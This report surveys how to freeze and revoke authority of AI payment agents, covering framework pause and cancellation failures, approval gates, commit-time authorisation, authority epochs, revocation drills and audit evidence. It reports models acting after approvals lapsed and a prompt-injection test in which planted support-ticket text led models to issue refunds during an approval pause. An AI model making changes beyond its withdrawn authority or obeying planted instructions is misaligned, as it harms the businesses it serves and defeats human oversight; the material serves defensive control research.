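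To find the limits of this failure, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. The 331 parallel actions due in later steps waited, because LangGraph finishes the current step and then stops. The 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch also waited. A payment placed directly after its own approval therefore waits for that approval in LangGraph, but actions on parallel branches in the same step can still run.

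LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning, so it repeats any actions the step took before the pause. If a step emails a supplier and then asks for approval, the supplier gets two emails. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the repetition by saving the work a run has already finished.

Cancellation fails when a tool runs in a worker thread, which runs separately and which the framework cannot interrupt. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run has ended, but the thread keeps running and completes its action, such as a payment. In LangGraph.js, even code without a separate thread kept running, because JavaScript cannot interrupt this kind of operation. OpenAI's framework avoids one version of the problem because it does not allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

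Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options. It can run consequential actions one at a time, let some of them run during a pause, or hold each one at a check that doesn't depend on the step's own schedule. Switching to a more robust workflow engine solves only part of this. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that records each completed action so that a restarted workflow doesn't repeat it. Temporal prevented repeats, but a parallel action still ran during the approval pause, and Temporal isn't documented as preventing this.

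### 215 leaks in 1,200 live runs

A parallel action can escape only if the model issues a consequential tool call together with another call. To see whether models do this, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and ran each 300 times. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent:

| Model | Runs in which an action escaped |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
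| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to produce the pattern. On a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o issued such calls together 14 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent. Newer models may behave differently.

Every time a model issued the calls together, the action ran despite the approval pause. The test's layout made this almost certain, because the pause was on one branch of the workflow and the consequential action was on a parallel branch. The 18 per cent therefore measures how often the models issued the calls together in these tasks, not how often payments would go ahead without approval if the approval step were placed directly before them.

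The pattern was rare in ordinary benchmark tasks. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In 71 of those turns the model made a consequential call, but never alongside a harmless lookup. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time, though GPT-4o made two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 consequential turns. Even then, τ-bench's own agent would have hidden the problem, because it keeps only the first tool call in each turn.

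These models tend to act in sequence, but this depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, the model issued both changes at once in all 500 runs. Jobs like this are common enough to matter, since the reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks include at least two changes.

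An attacker can also cause this pattern. When Khan planted text in a support ticket telling the model to issue a refund, GPT-4o issued the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went through during the pause.

Less evidence comes from real use. Khan found 13 public bug reports of stop controls failing, including a resumed run that restarted from the beginning and a cancelled run that continued to completion. None describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding on another action. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, but it may also be rare.

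### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything consequential, it sends SoundGate the identifier of the run and a key that names the action, such as "pay invoice 4711". It goes ahead only if the answer is "release". SoundGate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
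2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework can still start a parallel action, repeat a step or leave a thread running, but each must pass a check by SoundGate before it can affect anything. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. SoundGate also blocked the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks.

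The key has to stay the same when an action repeats. If the tool generates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate can't recognise a duplicate, and the supplier may get paid twice. If two different invoices share a key, SoundGate refuses the second. The invoice number combined with the supplier's name would make a good key.

SoundGate's checks add little delay. A typical check took 53 microseconds over a connection within one computer, or roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when each decision was saved to disk to survive a crash. In 20 τ-bench shop tasks with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about 1 millisecond to each, while a whole task took more than half a minute. Approving the changes by hand would take far longer.

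Connecting a tool to SoundGate takes about 22 lines of Python. Finding every tool that needs connecting is harder. SoundGate protects only the actions that pass through it, so if a developer forgets to connect a payment tool, it can still make payments during a freeze.

Khan shows how the operating system can catch such mistakes. The company can block the tools' network connections to everything except SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of quietly making a payment. Tools that act by writing to a shared file or passing messages to another program on the same computer need separate restrictions, because network rules don't cover them.

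A fault in SoundGate stops the company's payments, because a tool that can't reach it must not act. An action that nobody approves or rejects waits indefinitely unless the company adds a timer that rejects it after, say, an hour.

Whether SoundGate can stop the payment approved at 9:58 depends on which agent asks it. If the accounts-payable agent asks before queuing the payment, SoundGate releases the payment at 9:58 and has no further control over it. If the payment sub-agent asks at 10:02, just before contacting the bank, SoundGate refuses, provided the company cancelled the run at 10:00.

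However, a release is final. If the finance manager approves the payment at 9:58 and changes her mind at 10:00, SoundGate won't accept the second decision. It also doesn't check whether the supplier's account number has changed since the approval.

### Approvals that no longer match the action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about agents taking actions that their approvals did not cover. The advisories concern Claude Code, the code editor Cursor, and the open-source agent OpenClaw. The developers have fixed all 17 faults.

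In 12 cases, the product did something the user had not approved, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, Cursor hid some of a command's arguments from the user approving it, and Claude Code installed the latest version of a plugin when the user had approved a specific earlier one. Tying each approval to the exact details of the action, as Kodathala and colleagues recommend, addresses this kind of fault.

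In the other five cases, something changed after the approval. In one, OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In another, it ran an action that had been waiting in a queue while the operator tightened the policy. This case is very close to the payment example. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw sends the queued action to the machine that will run it. That leaves less time for the policy to change unnoticed, but it could still change before the machine acts.

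Santos-Grueiro selected the 17 advisories because they showed this problem, and 13 of them concern OpenClaw, so they don't measure how often approvals fail in general.

### Checking authority together with the action

Santos-Grueiro's answer is commit-time authorisation. The service that makes the change checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible operation as the change itself. It needs a justification J for the exact action c, and J has to meet five conditions:

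- **Live(J, c):** the approval covers this action and nobody has withdrawn it.
- **Current(J):** the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the supplier's account number.
- **Ready(J):** any earlier steps that the action depends on have finished.
- **Bound(J, c):** the request has the target, operation and content that the approval covers.
- **Eligible(J):** the agent may still act by this route, so nobody has cancelled this branch of its work.

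The owners of these facts sign their statements, so the agent can't make them up. The service allows the action only if

∃J: Live(J, c) ∧ Current(J) ∧ Ready(J) ∧ Bound(J, c) ∧ Eligible(J).

A single justification has to meet all five conditions. Suppose the finance manager approves an invoice when the supplier's record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and a deputy approves the invoice again but later withdraws that approval. A service that checked each condition separately would find that the manager's approval is live and that the deputy's is based on the current record. It would pay, although no live approval covers version 8. Commit-time authorisation prevents this by labelling each statement with the justification it belongs to. If the manager then approves version 8, that approval is enough despite the deputy's withdrawal.

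The check and the change also have to happen together. Santos-Grueiro tested several methods on a ticket system in which one service held the approvals and another held the tickets. The approval lapsed either before the final check or just after it, while the ticket stayed the same:

| Method | Approval lapses before the check | Approval lapses just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change goes through | Change goes through |
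| Check that the ticket is unchanged | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Recheck the approval and the ticket, then make the change | Refused | Change goes through |
| Commit-time authorisation | Refused | Refused |

Each method gave the same result in all 15 runs of each case, and all of them let legitimate changes through. These results follow from the methods' design, so they confirm that the software works as designed. They don't measure how often an approval lapses at such a moment.

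When different organisations hold the approval and the record, one operation can't cover both. In that case, Santos-Grueiro's system uses a reservation, which permits one exact action, works only once and soon expires. The approval service issues the reservation, and the receiving service uses it up while making the change.

A reservation can outlast the approval behind it. If it is valid for τ seconds and each service's clock is accurate to within ε seconds, the action can happen up to

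τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. With τ at 10 seconds and ε at a thousandth of a second, a payment reserved at 9:59:55 could still go through until just after 10:00:05, despite the freeze at 10:00.

Shorter reservations reduce this risk but cause more legitimate actions to fail. In a test with 16 programs working at once on separate records, about 96 per cent of changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and more than 99 per cent within a 300-millisecond one. The full process took about 50 milliseconds, and Santos-Grueiro's software added less than 1 millisecond on average compared with a simpler authorisation program.

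As with ACCA, a fact that the policy's writer forgets to list, such as the supplier's bank details, goes unchecked.

### What agents do when an approval lapses

An agent might notice that it has lost its authority and stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval lapsed or one of the conditions changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check.

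The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task through an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Tool for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

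Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse blocked some of its runs.

In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, an ordinary lookup would have revealed the change. GPT still went ahead with the task in 8 of those runs, and Sonnet did in 9.

Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen did worse, partly because in 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions it had sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. The checking tool helped only the models that used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

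A company should therefore tell an agent when it loses authority, but it can't rely on the agent to stop. Sometimes the agent gets no chance to stop. LangChain, another popular framework, can ask a person to approve a tool call and then run the call without checking whether anything has changed. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, LangChain made 28 unauthorised changes this way, and the model did not run between the change in circumstances and the action. Commit-time authorisation refused all 28 changes.

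Refusing an action at the last moment doesn't have to end the task. In another test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and published the results, but lost permission to publish to the live system without being told. When the publishing service didn't check for permission, they published to the live system in all 12 runs. When it did check, they never succeeded in doing so. In 11 of those 12 runs they published instead to a separate test system, which the instructions named as the approved alternative, and in the other run they stopped.

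Ordinary performance scores can hide these failures. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change in three τ-bench tasks. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the unauthorised change in all 12 runs. The benchmark gave every run full marks because it checks only whether the final database state is correct.

### Authority epochs

Shajari's ACCA, which bases an agent's authority on current evidence, uses a simpler check for old permissions. Each agent has an authority epoch, a version number that goes up whenever its effective authority changes. Every approved action carries the agent's epoch at the time of approval.

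In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point compares the two numbers and refuses it. The agent can ask again, but the system has to assess the order from the beginning under epoch 42. If εq is the epoch that an action carries and Epoch(t) is the current one, the rule is

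εq ≠ Epoch(t) ⇒ refuse.

The same rule would stop the 9:58 payment. The freeze raises the epoch from 41 to 42, so the payment no longer matches when the sub-agent tries to release it at 10:02. If the company lifts the freeze at 11:00, the epoch becomes 43. The old payment is still invalid, even though the agent has the same authority it had at 9:58. The company doesn't have to find and cancel each queued payment.

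ACCA uses one epoch number for all of an agent's authority, so removing the accounts-payable agent's access to old receipts would also invalidate every payment in the queue. Increasing the agent's authority would have the same effect.

The epoch also misses the withdrawal of a single approval, such as the compliance clearance in Shajari's earlier example, because the agent's overall authority stays the same. Shajari proposes a second version number for such changes but has not yet built it.

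The enforcement point also needs the current epoch. With an old copy, it could still read 41 at 10:02 and let the payment through. Shajari's prototype rejected outdated orders at a gateway in front of a simulated broker. Shajari did not test whether a real broker could compare epochs and place the order in one operation.

### What each design needs from the bank

| Design | What it checks | What it needs from the bank | What it can miss |
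|---|---|---|---|
| SoundGate | Whether someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, and whether the action is a repeat or needs approval | Nothing, if the company's own tools ask SoundGate before they contact the bank | An approval withdrawn after release, or a change in the facts behind it |
| Commit-time authorisation | Whether one current justification covers the exact action | To check the justification, or use up a reservation, in the same operation as the payment | Facts that the policy leaves out, or an approval withdrawn during a reservation |
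| Authority epoch | Whether the agent's overall authority has changed since the approval | To compare the epoch in the same operation as the payment | An approval withdrawn for one payment only |

SoundGate is the easiest to introduce because the company can do it alone. Commit-time authorisation gives the most complete protection, but the bank would have to change its software. With an epoch, the bank would only have to compare one number with a reliable current value.

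The company could also combine the designs by using SoundGate to block repeated payments and including the epoch among the facts it checks just before sending a payment.

Many banks will not change their systems for one customer's agents, so the company's last opportunity to check for a freeze is just before the payment sub-agent sends the instruction. If the instruction takes 200 milliseconds to reach the bank, the gap shrinks from the four minutes between 9:58 and 10:02 to a fifth of a second. With one payment every two minutes on average, a freeze at a random moment would have about a 1 in 600 chance of coming too late to stop a payment in transit. The sub-agent has to check before each payment. If it checks once for the whole queue and then sends seven payments, a freeze partway through won't stop the rest.

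In some payments, the bank first reserves the money and transfers it later, so the company can check again before the transfer. Khan points out that refusing the transfer doesn't release the reserved money, so somebody still has to cancel the reservation.

None of these designs can recall a payment that the bank has accepted. If the connection fails after SoundGate has released a payment but before the bank replies, SoundGate will refuse a second attempt as a duplicate. That prevents a double payment but could leave the supplier unpaid until someone checks the bank statement.

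## Proving that revoked authority can do nothing more

At 10:01 the company knows that the accounts-payable agent's software has confirmed the order to cancel, that its process has ended, and that the identity provider has revoked its token. Another payment still goes out at 10:02.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* explains how this can happen, using the example of a worker with two sources of authority. In the company's case, the worker is the payment sub-agent, which pays invoices under the accounts-payable grant and repays loans under the treasury grant. Before the freeze, the accounts-payable agent reserves 1,000 euros at the bank and queues a message telling the sub-agent to complete the payment. Cancelling the run, ending the process and revoking the token leave both the reservation and the message in place, and the sub-agent keeps running.

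A confirmed cancellation means only that a service has accepted or attempted a request to stop. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, both treat cancellation as cooperative, so the work may continue. Timers and queued jobs can also keep running after the process or token that started them is gone.

Shutting down the sub-agent would also stop the loan repayments, but leaving it running could let it complete the invoice payment under the treasury grant. The company therefore needs what the paper calls root-scoped quiescence (the "root" is the original grant). A revoked grant is quiescent once it can cause no further effects and the company knows how each piece of unfinished work under it ended. Work under other grants can continue.

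### Closing one grant

The paper's protocol gives each grant an epoch number, much as Shajari's ACCA does for an agent's overall authority. If the accounts-payable grant is in epoch 41, the company would close it like this:

1. Retire the epoch. A central ledger marks epoch 41 as retired and moves to 42. In the same operation it saves a list of every service and channel that the grant can reach, and of every message in transit.
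2. Stop new grants. The ledger refuses to issue, pass on or enlarge any authority under epoch 41. The sub-agent can still use authority that it already has.
3. Fence each service. Every service that can cause an effect, such as the bank's payment interface, starts to refuse requests under epoch 41.
4. Account for every carrier and message. Each queued job, timer, token and reservation has to end, lose its power to cause effects, or move to another valid grant.
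5. Move shared work. If the treasury grant is enough on its own to authorise a job, the ledger can switch the job to that grant.
6. Collect a signed report from each service and combine the reports into a verdict.

The fences don't all go up at the moment the ledger retires the epoch. Suppose the ledger acts at 10:00 and the bank's fence is ready at 10:03. The bank may accept a payment at 10:02 without breaking the protocol, but it must later issue a receipt that identifies the payment and the authority behind it. If k is the bank's acceptance of the payment, b the fence and r the receipt, the bank's own log has to show them in the order

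k ≺ b ≺ r.

Using the bank's log avoids having to compare its clock with the ledger's.

Messages in transit need separate treatment because two services can both truthfully report that they have nothing left to do while a message travels between them. The queue is empty because it has just sent the payment instruction, and the bank has no instruction because it hasn't arrived. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique number. If T is the list saved in step 1, S the messages that services report sending, and R the messages whose outcome they report, the company needs

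S = T = R.

The numbers themselves have to match. If the company only counted messages, a lost one and a duplicate could cancel out.

Moving shared work from one grant to another requires a new authorisation decision, and the move can't change the job or widen its effects. A job that either grant could authorise on its own can move, but a job that needs both has to stop. The 1,000-euro invoice payment can't move to the treasury grant, because that grant covers only loan repayments.

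### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete and the grant has no way left to cause an effect | The bank's fence is up and the company has accounted for every job and message |
| Not quiescent | At least one job, message or other route is still live, or a service has let through a payment that it should have refused | A timer is still set to start a payment run at 11:30 |
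| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, but the company knows of no live route | The bank hasn't confirmed its fence |

If the company knows of a live timer and is still waiting for evidence from the bank, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the bank's evidence can't make the timer harmless.

A timeout never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". Suppose the bank stops responding. It may have no payments left, or it may be holding one that will go out at noon. The company can't tell which, so declaring the grant quiescent after an hour would be wrong if the bank is still holding a payment. An expiry time that the bank enforces does count as evidence, provided the bank's clock is reliable and the limit also covers any jobs the reservation has started. For example, the bank might refuse to complete any reservation older than ten minutes.

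However, a service that never responds can keep a grant indeterminate forever. The company can still take other measures, such as calling the bank to have the account blocked.

### Past payments with unknown outcomes

Even when no further payment is possible, the company may not know which payments have already happened. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a 200-dollar hotel payment and gets no reply before the timeout. The company pauses the agent, but the payment may still be waiting at the provider, or it may have gone through and the reply was lost.

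Their solution is a payment service that writes every payment in a journal before giving it permission to proceed. A fence then stops new entries and new permissions. Let J be the payments in the journal, R those that can still happen and E those that have happened. The service keeps

R ∪ E ⊆ J,

and J can't grow after the fence. Once R is empty, E can't change either. To find out what E contains, the service still needs a truthful final answer from the provider for every payment in J. Nandi and colleagues proved these results in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

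Another test ran the service against a simulated provider in 864 combinations of event order, lost replies and restarts. The service fully accounted for the payment in 768 and correctly left the other 96 open, because the payment could still have happened. In a smaller test with eight cases for each strategy, clients that retried or checked the service's stored status resolved none of their cases. Clients that had the service query the provider again resolved six, and the other two payments were still pending.

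The journal can't show a payment that bypasses the service. If someone pays with a second set of bank credentials, the service's reports look the same as if the payment had never happened. Better reports from the service won't expose such a route, so the company has to make sure none exists.

### Tests of the protocol and of real servers

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* reports 17 tests, all of which had the expected result:

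| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the work but do nothing else | 2 | The late effect went through |
| Retire the epoch without a fence | 1 | The late effect went through; not quiescent |
| Retire the epoch and add a fence | 2 | The fence refused the late effect; quiescent |
| Restart the ledger, or use a program with an old copy of it | 2 | The fence refused the late effect; quiescent |
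| Move work to another valid grant | 1 | The work continued; quiescent |
| Accept two effects before the fence | 1 | Both had receipts; quiescent |
| Leave a job open or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Include a service that reveals nothing, or leave out a fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Request the final certificate again | 1 | An exact repeat returned the same certificate; altered requests failed |
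| Use one grant where a job needs two, invent a message, or reopen a closed channel | 3 | The ledger refused |

In the tests in the first three rows, a worker scheduled the effect before anyone tried to stop it, and only the fence changed the outcome. This fits Khan's finding that cancelling a run in an agent framework can leave its actions running.

The researchers then altered the test records in 44 ways, for example by changing a message's sending time to after the epoch ended. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that a simple mismatch wouldn't reveal the tampering. A separately written checker rejected all 44.

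Each effect in these tests was a harmless entry in a local file, with no bank, remote service or real payment involved. The checker had access only to what the test had recorded. The 17 cases don't show how often late effects happen in practice. A mathematical proof covers many more situations, but it assumes that the list of services is complete and that every fence works.

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides some evidence from tests on real server software, including Kubernetes, which manages applications across many computers, and the messaging systems NATS and Kafka. In Kubernetes, Santos-Grueiro paused a request after it passed its permission check, deleted the permission, and confirmed that a new request failed. The paused request still went through in all 30 trials.

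In NATS, the counters showed no stored or pending messages after a purge, but the application had already received one message and still published the result in all 30 trials. In Kafka, a request went through in all 10 trials after the system reported deleting the permission it relied on. Waiting for every server to apply the deletion didn't prevent this, because a request that had already passed its permission check could still finish.

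In repeat trials, Santos-Grueiro eliminated the late effects in Kubernetes by checking permission again, and in NATS by waiting for the outstanding work. Kafka needed both to block new use and to wait for earlier requests, which reduced throughput by 15 to 19 per cent in the test set-up. The trials deliberately paused work at the worst possible moment, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

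### A drill for the accounts-payable agent

The company can test its own freeze in the same way. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), which proposes a method for testing agents in realistic settings, suggests deliberately introducing revocations, outdated credentials, duplicate requests and missing evidence, then checking whether the system ends in the expected state. For payments, the company should use a copy of its system and a test account. Before each drill it sets up these items:

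| Planted item | What should happen after the freeze |
|---|---|
| An approved 1,000-euro invoice payment in the queue | The payment doesn't go out |
| A timer that starts a payment run 90 minutes later | The timer doesn't run, or the bank refuses its payments |
| A new sub-agent with its own token | The sub-agent can't pay or start another agent |
| A completed payment whose reply got lost | The payment appears once in the final account, and nobody repeats it |
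| A loan repayment under the treasury grant | The repayment goes out on time |

The company then orders the freeze at a random moment. It has to keep watching for longer than the longest delay it planted, so a drill with a 90-minute timer might last two hours. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent can trigger more activity. In this drill, for example, a program could automatically restart the agent. The paper also recommends that neither the agents nor the control under test be able to change the evidence.

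Each drill produces five results:

- The exposure window, from the order to the last payment that the bank accepts under the old grant. The company should take the second time from the bank's records, not from the agent's log.
- The number and value of late payments. A payment is late if the bank accepts it after a limit that the company set beforehand, such as 60 seconds after the order.
- Missed carriers, meaning planted items that the freeze report doesn't mention. A timer that nobody found counts as missed even if the bank refused its payments.
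- Wrongly stopped work, such as a loan repayment that failed or went out late.
- Whether the verdict was correct. The most serious mistake is to report "quiescent" while a planted item can still cause a payment.

*Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across clouds and devices, used similar measures in 24 runs of a 12-stage job. The test cancelled each job after three stages. Jobs that checked for a cancellation before each stage stopped at that point. Jobs that didn't check ran all 12 stages, eight or nine of them after the system had responded to the cancellation.

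The company also has to decide in advance how to treat borderline results. One test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs an agent's tools, counts anything that arrives in the same millisecond as the stop order as having come after it. Another stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. The company should count a failure like that, because repeating the drill until it passes and keeping only the final result would make the failure rate look lower than it is.

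### What 300 clean drills show

Engineers have long used zero-failure testing to demonstrate reliability, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes. Suppose each drill has the same probability f of a late payment and the drills are independent. The probability that n drills all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, a formula that *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) uses for software tests. To find the 95 per cent upper bound after 300 clean drills, the company solves

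(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a run of 300 clean drills would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Drills | Late payments | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Even a 1 per cent failure rate may be too high. The detector described earlier raises 9.5 real alarms a day. If the company froze the agent after each one and 1 per cent of freezes failed, a real incident would get past the freeze about every ten or eleven days. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a stricter limit of one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Showing with 99 per cent confidence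 that a system meets that limit takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests under the usual assumptions.

The drills also have to resemble real freezes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each type of case should be as likely in testing as it is in real use. If the company runs every drill on a quiet Tuesday morning, the results are weak evidence of how a freeze will work at the end of the month, when the queue is full.

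The drills may also not be independent. Suppose the company runs 300 drills in ten batches of 30, and every drill in a batch has the same settings and timing. In the worst case, each batch gives no more information than a single drill, so 300 clean drills would count as only ten and put the upper bound at 26 per cent.

Random drills can also miss a fault that depends on precise timing. Suppose a payment escapes only if the freeze arrives during the 200 milliseconds in which an instruction travels to the bank. With one payment every two minutes, a random freeze has a 1 in 600 chance of hitting that gap, so 300 random drills have about a 61 per cent chance of missing it every time. The company should therefore time some drills to hit such moments, and count them separately because they don't represent ordinary freezes.

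### New drills after a change

A clean record applies only to the system that produced it. If the company replaces its queue software, the new version might give out several payments at once and leave some of them running after a freeze. A new language model might issue more tool calls in parallel, and a new tool might contact the bank by a route without a fence.

Santos-Grueiro therefore ties every claim that a grant has closed to one configuration. After a change, the company can rely on an old claim only if it can show that the claim still holds. In the Kafka tests, even restarting a server invalidated its earlier evidence until the server had loaded a fresh copy of the permissions. The quiescence protocol also requires a new cut-off and new evidence if the list of services, the policy or the software connecting to a service changes.

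At two hours each, another 300 drills would take 600 hours on one test system, or 60 hours on ten. The company can begin with the parts that the change affects. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a process that identifies which kinds of use are most sensitive to a change and assigns extra tests to them. This may find new faults sooner, but the simple calculation above supports the 1 per cent figure for the changed system only after 300 new clean drills. The same applies after the company fixes a fault that a drill revealed.

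### The record an auditor can check

The entry "agent stopped at 10:00" could mean that someone made the decision, that a message went out, or that a bank blocked the agent's payments. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) proposes recording these facts separately for every service that has to act. Proof that the bank received the order doesn't show that the bank carried it out, and proof from the bank doesn't show whether a sub-agent has stopped. The document is an individual proposal to the IETF, not an agreed standard.

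For each freeze or revocation, an auditor should be able to check:

1. The order itself, including the grant, the person or system that issued it, the time, the reason and a signature. Schrock (2026), in *Revocation Statement*, another individual proposal, defines a format with similar fields.
2. The retired epoch and the versions of the software and policy in use.
3. The list of services that had to act. The company must fix this list before it looks at the replies, so that it can't quietly drop a service that fails to answer.
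4. For each service, when the order went out and arrived, and whether the service applied it, refused it, found that it had no effect, or couldn't tell.
5. The position of each fence in the service's own log.
6. Every payment that the bank accepted under the old grant before its fence went up, with its receipt and final outcome.
7. Every message that was in transit and how it ended.
8. Every job that moved to another grant, with the new authorisation.
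9. The verdict, along with any missing or conflicting evidence.
10. An independent observation of the result, such as the bank statement.
11. The drills for this version of the system, including the failures.

Abak counts an observer as independent only if neither the sender of the order nor the service enforcing it controls the observer. A different name or signing key isn't enough to make an observer independent. A monitoring program that the payment sub-agent can edit would fail this test, even if the program signs its reports with its own key.

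The auditor can compare the bank statement with the payments in the record. An extra payment on the statement would show that someone had bypassed the controls. Even if the two match, there may be a second set of credentials that nobody has used yet, so the auditor also needs the bank's list of everyone and everything that can pay from the account.

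## Restoring authority or ending it for good

By 11:00 the company has frozen the accounts-payable agent and shown that its old grant can't cause any more payments, but suppliers are still waiting for their money. Before the company restores, narrows or revokes the agent's authority, it has to preserve the evidence, resolve any payment whose outcome is unknown, and find the cause.

### Preserving the evidence and finding the cause

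An engineer who repairs an agent by deleting a planted instruction from its memory may also destroy the evidence of which payments the instruction influenced. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends isolating suspect material and recording its origins and everything derived from it before deleting anything. Planted instructions can also survive in copies, so the survey recommends that repairs cover summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, permissions, cached plans and shared files as well as the original memory.

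The company should copy its logs immediately, because outside services keep theirs for a limited time. Microsoft keeps Entra's risk detections for up to 90 days, and an investigation into a slow fraud could last longer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for running agents that would also record how long a revocation took to spread, which actions finished before it, and what exposure remained.

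The right remedy depends on the cause. If a thief copied the agent's token, issuing new credentials may be enough. If a thief used an employee's stolen password to alter the supplier file, the agent worked as designed, and permanently revoking its authority would leave the real weakness in place. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots, makes a similar distinction. It calls for reducing a system's authority when the system drifts from its certified behaviour, but for a new certification or a new definition of where it may operate when its surroundings change, because the old tests no longer match the conditions.

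### Payments with an unknown outcome

Suppose the bank never confirmed a 1,000-euro payment that the payment sub-agent sent at 9:59, so the company doesn't know whether it went through.

*Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) compares four ways of handling this problem. In its example, a refund goes through but the confirmation is lost. The person who requested the refund then loses permission to make refunds before a replacement program takes over. Marla and Bhatnagar ran each method on 42 scripted histories, which combined 14 sequences of events with three kinds of payment provider. One kind recognises repeated requests for a limited time, another lets the program look up an earlier request, and the third does neither.

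| What the replacement program does | Histories handled correctly | Refunds correctly completed | Correctly left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again under the old permission | 30 of 42 | 15 | 0 |
| Checks the permission, then sends again | 36 of 42 | 15 | 6 |
| Sends again with the same identifying key | 31 of 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Looks up the earlier request and never resends | 42 of 42 | 21 | 6 |

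Each method also correctly refused 15 refunds. The results were the same in LangGraph and Temporal.

After someone had withdrawn the permission, checking it prevented new refunds. But in six histories the permission was still valid, and the program paid twice. Reusing the key failed to prevent duplicates in nine histories, because the provider either couldn't recognise a repeat or had stopped checking for one.

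The look-up method kept the money reserved in the six histories it couldn't resolve. An empty reply from a provider doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the first request may still be on its way. The program looked up refunds with a separate read-only permission, which stayed valid after the program lost permission to pay. The company needs the same arrangement so an investigator can query the bank while payments are frozen.

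Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the four methods, the simulated providers and the checker themselves, and no real money moved. The counts depend on the histories they chose, so we can't tell from them how often each method would fail in practice.

Before a task resumes, Marla and Bhatnagar ask whether a new payment is allowed now, whether the earlier one could still go through, and whether lasting evidence establishes what happened. If a payment remains unresolved, the company can block that invoice, keep the money reserved, and let the agent resume its other work.

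### Who may lift the freeze

The agent can't lift its own freeze, because a hijacked agent would do so at once. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), which studies agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, requires a person to authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy but requires no authorisation for reductions. Eide and Holt also make reductions automatic and leave increases to human review. They argue that a mistaken restriction can be undone, while the harm from too much authority may be permanent.

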